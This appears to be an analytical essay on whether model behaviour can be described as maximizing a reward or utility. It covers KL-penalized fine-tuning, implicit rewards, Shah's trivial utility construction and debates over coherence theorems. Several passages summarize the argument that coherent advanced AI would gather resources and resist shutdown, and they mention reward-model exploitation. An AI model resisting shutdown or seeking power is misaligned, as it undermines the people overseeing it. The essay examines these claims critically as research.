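The same model can therefore be described as favoring A, nothing, or B, and its probabilities alone give no reason to choose one description. In plain maximization, every policy is optimal under a zero reward. With the penalty, the zero reward in the middle row makes p0 the only optimum, so all the information about the behavior is in the reference model rather than the reward.

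For a tuned model, the training history supplies a reference, and the choice of reference affects training. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained stably with a KL penalty, but with an entropy bonus it exploited flaws in the reward model even at a tenth of the learning rate. But knowing p0 and β only lets us calculate an implicit reward, and we can still calculate one for the noisy model.

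### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the KL tilt as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of some evidence, and the optimal tuned model is the posterior. In the toy example, subtracting 1 from every reward makes the likelihoods 0.37, 1 and 0.37. The tilted model then gives the probabilities of a forecaster who started with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and saw a sign that is 2.7 times as likely before wet weather. Training approximates this posterior by reducing KL(q‖p*), which statisticians call variational inference.

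On this account, a developer first chooses a target distribution and then approximates it. Either step can go wrong on its own, and the second doesn't have to involve training. For example, a developer can stop a model from cursing by discarding any response that contains a curse and sampling again, which keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that calling this kind of fine-tuning reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". The objective can be written as a plain expected reward only if the reward is r(y) + β log p0(y) − β log q(y), which changes whenever the policy q changes. They also argue that maximizing reward without the divergence term produces degenerate text, and that some methods that minimize a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning.

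Their main example is a method by Khalifa and colleagues. The developer states what the texts should be like as a group, for instance that all should be about sports and half should mention a female character. The method then looks for the distribution closest to the original model that meets those conditions. In cases like the toy model, the solution is again a KL tilt. To make the toy model forecast wet weather half the time, we would need a reward of 0.85 for B at β = 1. The developer chooses the proportion, and the reward is only a number calculated to produce it.

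The argument gives good reason to think that the divergence term matters, but it doesn't make the description any less vacuous. Every model that the condition on zeros allows is also the exact posterior for some evidence, with a likelihood proportional to q/p0. The noisy toy model, for example, is the posterior for evidence of this kind, although nobody observed any.

### Should a good model be random?

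Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the texts with the highest reward, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. In an example adapted from Khalifa and colleagues' work, a model was trained with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Repeating the word did not increase the reward, but the model still ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible, and its texts varied very little.

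The objective did not require that outcome. Any mixture of texts that all contain "Paris" earns the maximum reward, including the original model's output filtered to keep only those texts, but training happened to end at a repetitive mixture. With a small KL penalty, texts with equal rewards would keep their original relative proportions, and the optimum would be close to the filtered output.

They also claim, more strongly, that even if one text were truly the best, we would not want a model to produce only that text. In an online discussion of the argument, one commenter disagreed, arguing that the best action is usually not random. The commenter suggested that someone who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly, and that staying close to web text is a shortcut. Another participant replied that staying close to existing text protects against bad feedback, and that feedback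 may never become reliable for a goal like telling the truth.

The first commenter's point is convincing for a translation or a proof, where one good output is enough. Korbak and colleagues partly accept it for such tasks, though they note that a full distribution also lets us measure the model's uncertainty. The point is much weaker when the user wants the probabilities themselves, as with a weather forecast.

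### A reward fixed before training

If we keep to the reward that the developer chose, the claim that the tuned model maximizes it can be false. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a test. At the optimum, the quantity

r(y) − β log( q(y)/p0(y) )

is the same for every response to a prompt. Take the fine-tuned version with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the grader who rewards B. At β = 1 the quantity is −0.47 for A, 2.10 for B and 0.69 for C, so this model does not maximize the grader's reward under the penalty. Its score falls short of the best possible score by β KL(q‖p*), which is 0.51. If we use the implicit reward instead, the quantity is zero for every response by construction, and no model can fail the test.

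Real training often misses the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms optimize only approximations of the objective. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how far tuned models were from the result of perfect training. If a share a of raters prefers one response to another, the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability ratio of the first to the second by (a/(1 − a))^(1/β). They used this formula to calculate how often a perfectly trained model would give the preferred response the higher probability.

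On one set of comparisons, four tuned models with about 7 billion parameters gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40 to 42 percent of pairs. Perfect training would have achieved 93 to 99 percent, taking the median over a range of values of β. Adjusting for the length of responses raised the models' results to 53 or 54 percent. Some of the gap may arise because the models' developers trained them on other people's preferences. However, Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking, and that tuned models ranked many pairs wrongly even in the training data.

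A model can have a higher implicit reward for one response and still produce another more often, because the implicit reward measures how the probabilities changed from the reference model. The noisy toy model has a higher implicit reward for B than for A, but it answers A 45 percent of the time and B 35 percent. Saying on this basis that the model "prefers" B describes the change in probabilities, not the answer a user will see more often.

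### Objectives with narrow targets

A model that maximized the chosen reward perfectly might still surprise its developer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines the optimum at common settings. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model, the optimum makes the better one exp(Δr/β) times as probable, where Δr is the difference in reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. With a difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, that factor is e^100, or more than 10⁴³, so the penalty is too weak to preserve any variety between the two.

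Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, found the same effect in training on human preferences. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer one response, 20 percent prefer another, and the reference model finds both equally probable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards are the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2, up to a constant. With β = 1, the optimal model produces the responses in those proportions, just as a language model is optimal for its own log-probability when the entropy bonus has a weight of one. But developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Setting it to 0.1 raises the proportions to the tenth power and rescales them, so the optimal model produces the majority's choice 99.9999 percent of the time.

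Their remedy splits the KL penalty into a bonus for entropy and a penalty for text that is improbable under the reference model, and weights each separately. An entropy weight of one restores the raters' proportions, apart from the influence of the reference model. They got the best results with a smaller weight. One reason may be that some disagreement between raters is error, in which case favoring the majority removes noise. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed on 37 percent of the comparisons.

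Equal rewards cause a different problem. In mathematics, developers often give every correct answer a reward of 1. The optimum then keeps correct answers in their original proportions at any β, so a rare correct method stays rare relative to a common one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also proves this. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to produce 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favored. The narrow target cannot explain every such run, because a run that produced only 2s would also have missed the optimum.

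To keep both answers, GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward for good responses that the reference model finds less probable. Suppose A and B both count as good in the toy model. At β = 1, keeping A's reward at 1 and raising B's to 1.51 would make them equally probable at the optimum. When GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the reward this way, many of their runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. They had decided which distribution they wanted and then calculated a reward for it. This is sensible when designing a system, since training may fail to reach that distribution. If we do the same calculation on a finished model, we learn only what its probabilities already are.

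### Does the implicit reward predict anything new?

An implicit reward would have more content if it also predicted people's judgments of responses outside the training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests this by comparing implicit rewards with explicit reward models. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole text, which is a list of numbers the network produces internally. The researchers trained both kinds from the same six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons and loss function. The table gives the percentage of new pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

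| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit rewards did worst relative to the explicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit rewards did about as well or better, and the researchers leave open why.

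A network can learn an accurate implicit reward without learning to generate good responses. The researchers tested this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0 percent, yet the language model never produced a correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends only on the ratio of a route's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before. If a correct route's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its implicit reward rises a lot, but the model will still almost never produce it.

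The paper's explanation is that training an implicit reward raises the probabilities of particular tokens. Probabilities must add up to one, so making "wet" more probable can make "rainy" less probable at the same position, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing. An explicit reward model computes its reward from hidden representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

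A smaller experiment isolates the effect. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward to favor agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time, which means they favored disagreement almost every time. Someone who had seen only the original responses might reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the tuned models' implicit reward was for agreeing.

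## Why can any behavior be described as maximizing a utility?

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples gave an agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the same recipe to define a utility that depends on an agent's whole history. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let a be a possible next action. The utility is

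U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn per step, so it maximizes U whatever it does. Shah was criticizing the argument that coherence theorems show advanced AI must pursue goals. The next section examines that argument.

### A repair for tasks that can end

A commenter whose paper Shah had cited pointed out a gap. If a task can end, an agent might give up utility now to keep going and get more later.

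Suppose a deterministic model always completes "Tomorrow will be" with "cold" and then ends the text, but would add "dry" if the completion already began with "mostly". Shah's utility gives "cold" a total of 1. It gives "mostly dry" 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, which is also a total of 1, so the model's behavior is no longer the only optimal one. If the model would also add "today" after "mostly dry", the longer completion gets a total of 2, and the model's behavior is not optimal.

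The commenter's fix keeps the utility at 0 forever once the agent has deviated. "Mostly dry today" then gets a utility of 0, and "cold" is the single best answer. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed a task that never ends, for which either version works.

The repair has a drawback for language models, because developers can write the start of a response and let the model continue it. If they write "mostly", every continuation earns 0 under the repaired utility, so the utility no longer accounts for the model's choice of "dry". *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* mentions that any policy can also be made optimal by rewarding each early action enough to outweigh everything that could follow. For texts of up to two tokens, we can give 2 for matching the model's first token and 1 for matching its second. "Cold" then earns 2, "mostly dry" earns 1, and "dry" is still the best continuation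 of "mostly".

### Earlier versions

The paper Shah cited was by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, they propose training agents on rewards learned from people's feedback. To argue that a suitable reward exists, they let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. An optimal agent then stays in H. (This assumes that some policy can keep the history in H whatever the environment does.)

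If we choose H to contain only the histories that a given policy produces, we get the repaired version of Shah's utility. But Leike and colleagues wanted to show that their project was possible in principle, not that describing behavior in terms of rewards is uninformative. They added that a real reward model might be unable to represent or learn such a reward. A developer who chooses H before training can also find that the trained agent produces histories outside it.

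Daniel Dewey had come closer to Shah's point in the 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey defined a class of agents that maximize the expected utility of their whole history of observations and actions, and asked whether they share a characteristic pattern of behavior. They do not, because the class includes every agent. For any agent, we can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which every action is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 to all others. A single wrong action gives the whole history a utility of 0, so Dewey's version already included the repair.

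In an online discussion of Dewey's paper, a critic objected that the new agent still contains the original, because calculating the utility requires knowing what the original would do. Someone replied, correctly, that the two still behave identically. But the critic had identified why the construction predicts nothing. To work out the utility of an action in a new situation, we must already know whether the agent would take it.

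Shah said he thought he had seen the construction elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, also credits the observation to others. One commenter had previously called it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Shah later wrote that James Dreier's 1996 philosophy paper *Rational Preference* contained basically all of the post's technical content.

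### When are two outcomes the same?

Dreier's paper is about choices between outcomes. Suppose someone chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple. No ranking of the three fruits fits these choices, just as no ranking fitted those of the traveler who flew in circles. But we could count an apple chosen over a pear and an apple chosen over a plum as different outcomes. The following ranking, from best to worst, then fits:

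1. an apple when the alternative is a pear
2. a pear
3. a plum
4. an apple when the alternative is a plum

We can always count a pear offered the first time and a pear offered the second time as different outcomes, because they are available at different times. Filipović (2024) explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that this removes any cycle of preferences. Dreier concluded that nobody can reveal inconsistent preferences through behavior alone.

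Shah's histories are the extreme case, because each one includes everything that came before. The agent therefore never faces the same outcome in two different choices, so its choices cannot conflict. A language model that picks whichever of two policies comes first in the prompt seems to reverse its preference when we swap them. But its preference has not reversed if we count "policy X, listed first" and "policy X, listed second" as different outcomes.

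The philosopher John Broome noticed the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. These preferences form a cycle, yet they seem reasonable. The cycle disappears if we treat staying at home out of cowardice and staying at home without cowardice as different outcomes.

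Broome wanted to allow only some distinctions of this kind. His rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, a policy would presumably be the same outcome wherever the prompt lists it, so the model's reversal would count as inconsistent.

The rule creates a problem for followers of David Hume, who hold that combinations of preferences can be irrational but single preferences cannot. If any distinction between outcomes is allowed, no combination is irrational either. If some distinctions are forbidden, rationality requires people to be indifferent between certain outcomes, which a Humean denies. Broome concluded that this moderate Humean position is untenable.

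It is also hard to say what the rule permits. Filipović thinks it allows Maurice's distinction if staying at home really would be cowardly, while Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, thinks it forbids the distinction. Filipović also discusses a variant in which Maurice would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having turned down a trip to real ones. To decide whether feeling silly justifies the distinction, we would already need to know whether the preference is rational.

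Dreier tried to save the Humean view without such a rule. If Maurice's redescribed choices are consistent, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because turning down the mountains makes staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine it, and if he would still prefer the mountains, his preferences are inconsistent after all.

Mamou objects that people whose choices make sense can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she makes them because she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She has no particular reason to prefer home to the mountains, so she fails the test. But Mamou seems to apply the test to the wrong pair. For Mauricette, we should split Rome, rather than home, into two outcomes and ask whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home. She probably would.

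Filipović's objection is more serious. Herb cares only about the return on his investments, but he likes Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault and hates them when the alternative is Volkswagen. He could easily have all the imagined preferences that Dreier requires and so count as rational. Dreier's test can therefore rule people out, but it also passes preferences that look plainly circular. The test would be even harder to apply to a language model. We could ask the model about the imaginary choice, but its answer would be more behavior, which someone determined to find a fit could also redescribe.

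Mamou thinks that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, and that we need a separate theory of which descriptions are good. Filipović replies that this assumption alone excludes very little, because Herb does care which alternative is on offer. He would rather give up finer descriptions and accept that the demand for consistent rankings applies only in some areas of life.

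### Revealed preference in economics

Economists have had a similar dispute over revealed preference, the approach that identifies a person's preferences with their choices. In an example Amartya Sen published in 1993, a friend offers you one of two desserts and will eat the other. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered both apples, you politely take the small one so that your friend gets the big one. Your choices form a cycle and so appear inconsistent, but Sen argued that we cannot tell whether choices are inconsistent without looking beyond them to the person's aims and values.

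Another criticism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone who picks up a wax apple, thinking it is real, has not revealed a preference for wax. Johanna Thoma, who defends revealed preference, accepts that economists need some information about people's beliefs to describe their options. But she argues that this is a limited concession, because choices can still define preferences once the options have been described.

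But much depends on that description. The philosopher Schwarz asks how we know that someone who chose an apple over a banana was choosing an option that yields an apple if the apple is real and a wax apple if it is not. An observer has to settle which goods and which possible states of the world matter, and what each option would yield in each state. Even on Thoma's defense, the choices alone do not determine how to describe them. If the observer may adjust the description until the choices fit, the claim that the person maximizes a utility is empty again.

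### A model that samples

Shah's definition refers to *the* action that the policy would take after a given history. A model that samples has no such action.

Extending the definition can't make the toy model the only optimum, because no plain reward does, as the section on removing the entropy term showed. If every answer that the model might give has a utility of 1, every policy is optimal. If each answer's utility equals its probability, the toy model averages 0.38, but always answering A would average 0.5.

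The alternative is to treat the random draw as part of the situation. A computer samples by generating random numbers and combining them with the model's scores. One method is the Gumbel-max trick, for which *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) gives the formula

y = argmax ( log p(y) + g(y) )

Here each g(y) is a separate random draw from the Gumbel distribution, which is fixed and shaped like a lopsided bell. In practice the method chooses one token at a time, but we can apply it to the toy model's whole completions. If the draws for A, B and C are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, the totals are −0.49, 0.30 and −2.01, so the answer is B. Over many draws, the method reproduces the toy model's probabilities.

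Once the draws are fixed, the answer is fixed too, so Shah's construction works and gives B a utility of 1 after this prompt with these draws. Researchers do fix the draws in practice. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that imitates student writing. The system records the noise behind a piece of text, changes the score requested in the prompt, and replays the same noise to produce a similar text of a different quality.

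The trick also explains the entropy bonus. With the draws included, log p(y) + g(y) is a plain reward, and the sampler always picks the answer that maximizes it. An improbable answer needs a large draw to be picked. When an answer y is picked, its draw averages 0.58 − log p(y), where 0.58 is the mean of the Gumbel distribution. This average is 1.27 for A, 1.78 for B and 2.19 for C. Averaged over all the model's answers, the picked answer's draw is 0.58 plus the entropy, or 1.61. Apart from the constant, the entropy bonus therefore equals the average reward from the picked answer's draw.

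However, this description covers the sampling software as well as the model. Another sampler might draw one number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and C otherwise. It produces the same probabilities, but Shah's utility for it is a different function, defined on different draws. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* points out that mechanisms that produce the same probabilities cannot be told apart from their output alone.

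The two samplers can still differ in what they would have written if the prompt had been different and the random draw the same. Suppose a new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25. With a draw of 0.78, the second sampler switches from B to C, even though B's probability rose by a larger factor than C's. The Gumbel method never makes such a switch. For this reason, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) specifies an exact sampling mechanism in order to determine what a model would have written under other conditions.

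### Comparison with the entropy result

Both results construct a quantity from the behavior that the behavior then maximizes, but they differ in several ways.

| | Entropy result | Shah's construction |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a number | Each response to a prompt | Each action after a history |
| What the agent maximizes | Expected reward plus entropy | Expected total utility |
| Can the policy be random? | Yes, if every response has some probability | Only if the history includes the random draw |
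| Is the policy the only optimum? | Yes | Yes, on histories it can reach, with the repair if tasks can end |
| What would restore content? | A reward calculated from a few features | A utility that depends on a few features of the outcome |

The rewards in the entropy result also contain more information than the utilities in Shah's construction. The toy model's reward for A exceeds its reward for B by 0.51, which means A is 5/3 times as probable as B. Shah's utility of 1 could just as well be 1,000, because it only marks which action the agent takes.

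Shah's agent maximizes an ordinary expected utility, but the entropy result requires a bonus that depends on the probabilities themselves, not just on what happens.

The last row of the table is the hardest to apply to text. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* argues that saying something maximizes a utility is informative when the utility depends only on certain things, such as the final state of the world. In chess, many sequences of moves lead to the same final position, so a utility defined on final positions cannot reward each move separately. But the final state of a text is the whole text, which records every token the model chose, so any deterministic model maximizes a utility that is 1 for the text it produces and 0 for any other.

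Shah similarly doubted that, in the physical world, restricting utility to states would be enough unless the states were very coarse. For a forecasting model, a coarse utility might depend only on what the forecast predicts, not on how the user worded the question. A model that always answers "mostly dry" to "Tomorrow will be" and "mostly wet" to "The weather tomorrow will be" could then maximize that utility only if dry and wet forecasts had equal utility.

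## Do coherence theorems rule anything out?

Shah was criticizing an argument common among people who worry about advanced AI. The argument starts from the claim that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes throw away things it values. A sufficiently advanced AI would not do that, so it must maximize the expected value of some utility function. Such agents tend to gather resources and resist being shut down, so advanced AI is dangerous. The theorems that people cite for the first claim exclude some patterns of choice, but only after someone has specified what counts as an outcome.

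### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit a utility function. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
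- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 percent chance of X to a 30 percent chance of Y when both come with the same alternative Z. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

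Suppose someone prefers a dry day to a cloudy one and a cloudy day to a wet one. We can give the dry day a utility of 1 and the wet day 0. The axioms imply that some gamble between dry and wet is as good as a cloudy day. If that gamble has a 60 percent chance of being dry, the cloudy day gets a utility of 0.6. These three utilities determine every other choice between gambles on the three kinds of weather. For instance, the person must prefer a cloudy day to a coin toss between dry and wet, because the coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.5.

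People break these rules. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If u is their utility function, the first preference requires

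0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

and the second requires the opposite. No utility function over amounts of money fits both, so the theorem does rule something out.

Dreier pointed out that the usual advice to maximize expected utility is odd, because someone who violates the axioms has no utility function to maximize and someone who satisfies them is already maximizing one. The advice therefore adds nothing to the axioms. The theorem also gives no reason to obey them, which requires a different kind of argument.

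### Losing three pennies

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. The agent then has what it started with, minus three pennies. A trader can repeat this cycle, called a money pump, until the agent runs out of money.

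No agent with a utility function over fruit and money would make all three trades. If a penny is worth c, the trades require

u(cherry) − u(apple) > c

u(banana) − u(cherry) > c

u(apple) − u(banana) > c

The left sides add up to zero, because each fruit appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right sides add up to 3c, so the agent would need zero to be greater than 3c.

### Thornley's objection

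Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent we cannot represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results usually cited and argued that no such theorem exists.

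| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | When preferences fit expected utility | No mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem | What consistent degrees of belief look like | No constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Which policies are not dominated | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

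Money pumps connect the axioms to losses, but Thornley argues that they cannot establish completeness. Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but it rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent that is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollars will prefer one of them if a dollar is added to it. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still have no preference if the egg came with an extra dollar. The axiom looks harmless because an agent with two options has to choose one even if it has no preference.

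Agents with gaps can be money-pumped. The owner of the egg swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Both trades seem permissible, but together they leave the owner a dollar poorer. The owner was free to refuse either trade, whereas in the fruit example refusing a trade would have gone against the agent's preferences. An agent with gaps can therefore protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would keep the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg.

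Thornley also shows that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose Y is worse than X, and the agent turned down X to choose between Y and Z later. The rule forbids Y, so the agent must take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse and taken X.

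Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* offers a money pump for each of the four axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that preferences are complete.

Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other, and no closed loop of moves has a positive total price. If the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1. Otherwise the loop would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the result but answered that it rules out only cycles, which isn't enough to establish a utility function. Shah had already said that the setup assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move.

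The two eventually agreed on the mathematics but disagreed on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had only left out an assumption, as people often do when they put a theorem into ordinary English. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought completeness quite reasonable and called the title "just straightforwardly wrong", since the cited theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence. The title is provocative, but these replies don't refute Thornley's substantive point. The claim that any agent without a utility function will incur losses needs completeness as a premise, and nobody in the exchange derived completeness from the avoidance of losses.

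Thornley says that we cannot represent an agent with gaps in its preferences as maximizing expected utility, while Shah says that we can represent any agent that way. Both are right, because Thornley is talking about preferences over things like eggs and albums, and Shah is talking about behavior over whole histories. An agent that follows Thornley's rule treats the egg minus a dollar differently depending on what it has turned down, and a utility function over whole histories can describe that.

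### The same apple at the start and the end

The charge of emptiness is easiest to see in the proof about fruit. The utilities cancelled because the apple at the end was the same outcome as the apple at the start. If outcomes include the whole history, they are different outcomes, and the three inequalities require only that

u(apple after three trades) − u(apple at the start) > 3c

An agent that enjoys trading could easily satisfy this. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts reply to Shah, gives the example of someone who pays an airline to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The passenger ends up back in the same place with less money, but nobody would call this a money pump, because the passenger wanted to visit Paris.

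People who make the Allais choices can use the same defense, saying that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing in a lottery they would probably have lost anyway. If these count as different outcomes, the two inequalities no longer conflict.

No observed behavior is incoherent if preferences range over whole histories. Shah pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies whether outcomes are states of the world or whole histories, and that choosing states is an additional assumption. He also thought it should seem strange to derive a catastrophe from the theorem alone. Most of its axioms concern gambles. In a world without chance, the axioms require only a consistent ranking of outcomes, and some consistent ranking of histories fits any behavior.

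### Can coherence change the odds?

Grace accepted that some utility function fits any behavior, but denied that this makes coherence irrelevant. A consideration that rules nothing out can still matter by making some behaviors more likely.

What coherence implies about an agent's behavior depends on which outcomes the agent cares about. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, twice. Pressing left first switches the agent off, and the second press then has no effect. Pressing right first keeps it on, and the second press brings about either X or Y. If the agent cares only about the final state, the possible outcomes are off, X and Y. If all rankings of these outcomes are equally likely, off comes first in a third of them, so a coherent agent stays on in two thirds of cases.

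Now suppose the agent cares about the sequence of presses. There are four sequences, left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right, and two begin with each button. If all rankings of the four are equally likely, the agent switches itself off half the time. Knowing that the agent is coherent then doesn't help us predict which button it will press first.

More general theorems about when agents tend to seek power have the same limitation. They can support predictions about agents with coherent preferences over states of the world, but not about agents with such preferences over histories of actions and observations. Grace's point about probability is therefore correct for some sets of outcomes but doesn't apply to others.

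### Pressure on agents that already have preferences

Grace also argues that coherence depends partly on an agent's internal preferences and beliefs, so an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the program prefers that its user have a good membership and more money, both the program and its makers have reason to change how it weighs the two.

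Grace compares this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying their time together, and the other is arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still for now, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences may change, and Grace expects the result to resemble the original. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on about twelve than to come to value its exact history of trades. It would also waste less, and so pursue its goals more effectively.

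This is a plausible account of agents that have something like preferences and some means of correcting them. Grace admits nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She also says the arguments do not obviously apply to a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, which is how some people would describe a language model.

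In the discussion that followed, Grace and Shah found that they mostly agreed. Grace distinguished weakly goal-directed systems, in which outcomes sometimes affect decisions, from strongly goal-directed ones, which pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments give a weakly goal-directed system some reason to become strongly goal-directed. His objection was to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) adopts this position, concluding that systems that start with a minimal degree of goal-directedness face some pressure toward coherence.

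In a review of Shah's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, agreed that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behavior, but doubted that the writers Shah criticized had claimed this. On Kosoy's reading, they meant only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. This reading is charitable, though Shah says he used to hear the stronger argument, that the theorems do imply goal-directed behavior, fairly often. Kosoy also defended studying strongly goal-directed agents even if we hope to build less goal-directed ones, much as chemists need to understand atoms before molecules.

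### What would it mean for a real system to maximize utility?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Grace had not resolved the main difficulty, which is that every agent maximizes some utility function if we define utility functions purely by behavior. Grace appealed to internal preferences instead, but in a footnote she identified them partly by their tendency to produce actions that favor certain outcomes, which is again behavior. In the comments on the AI Impacts reply, Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters. Health points are clearly related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, such as that having more is always better. But nobody knows what a person's health points are, and a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing them would understand livers less well as a result.

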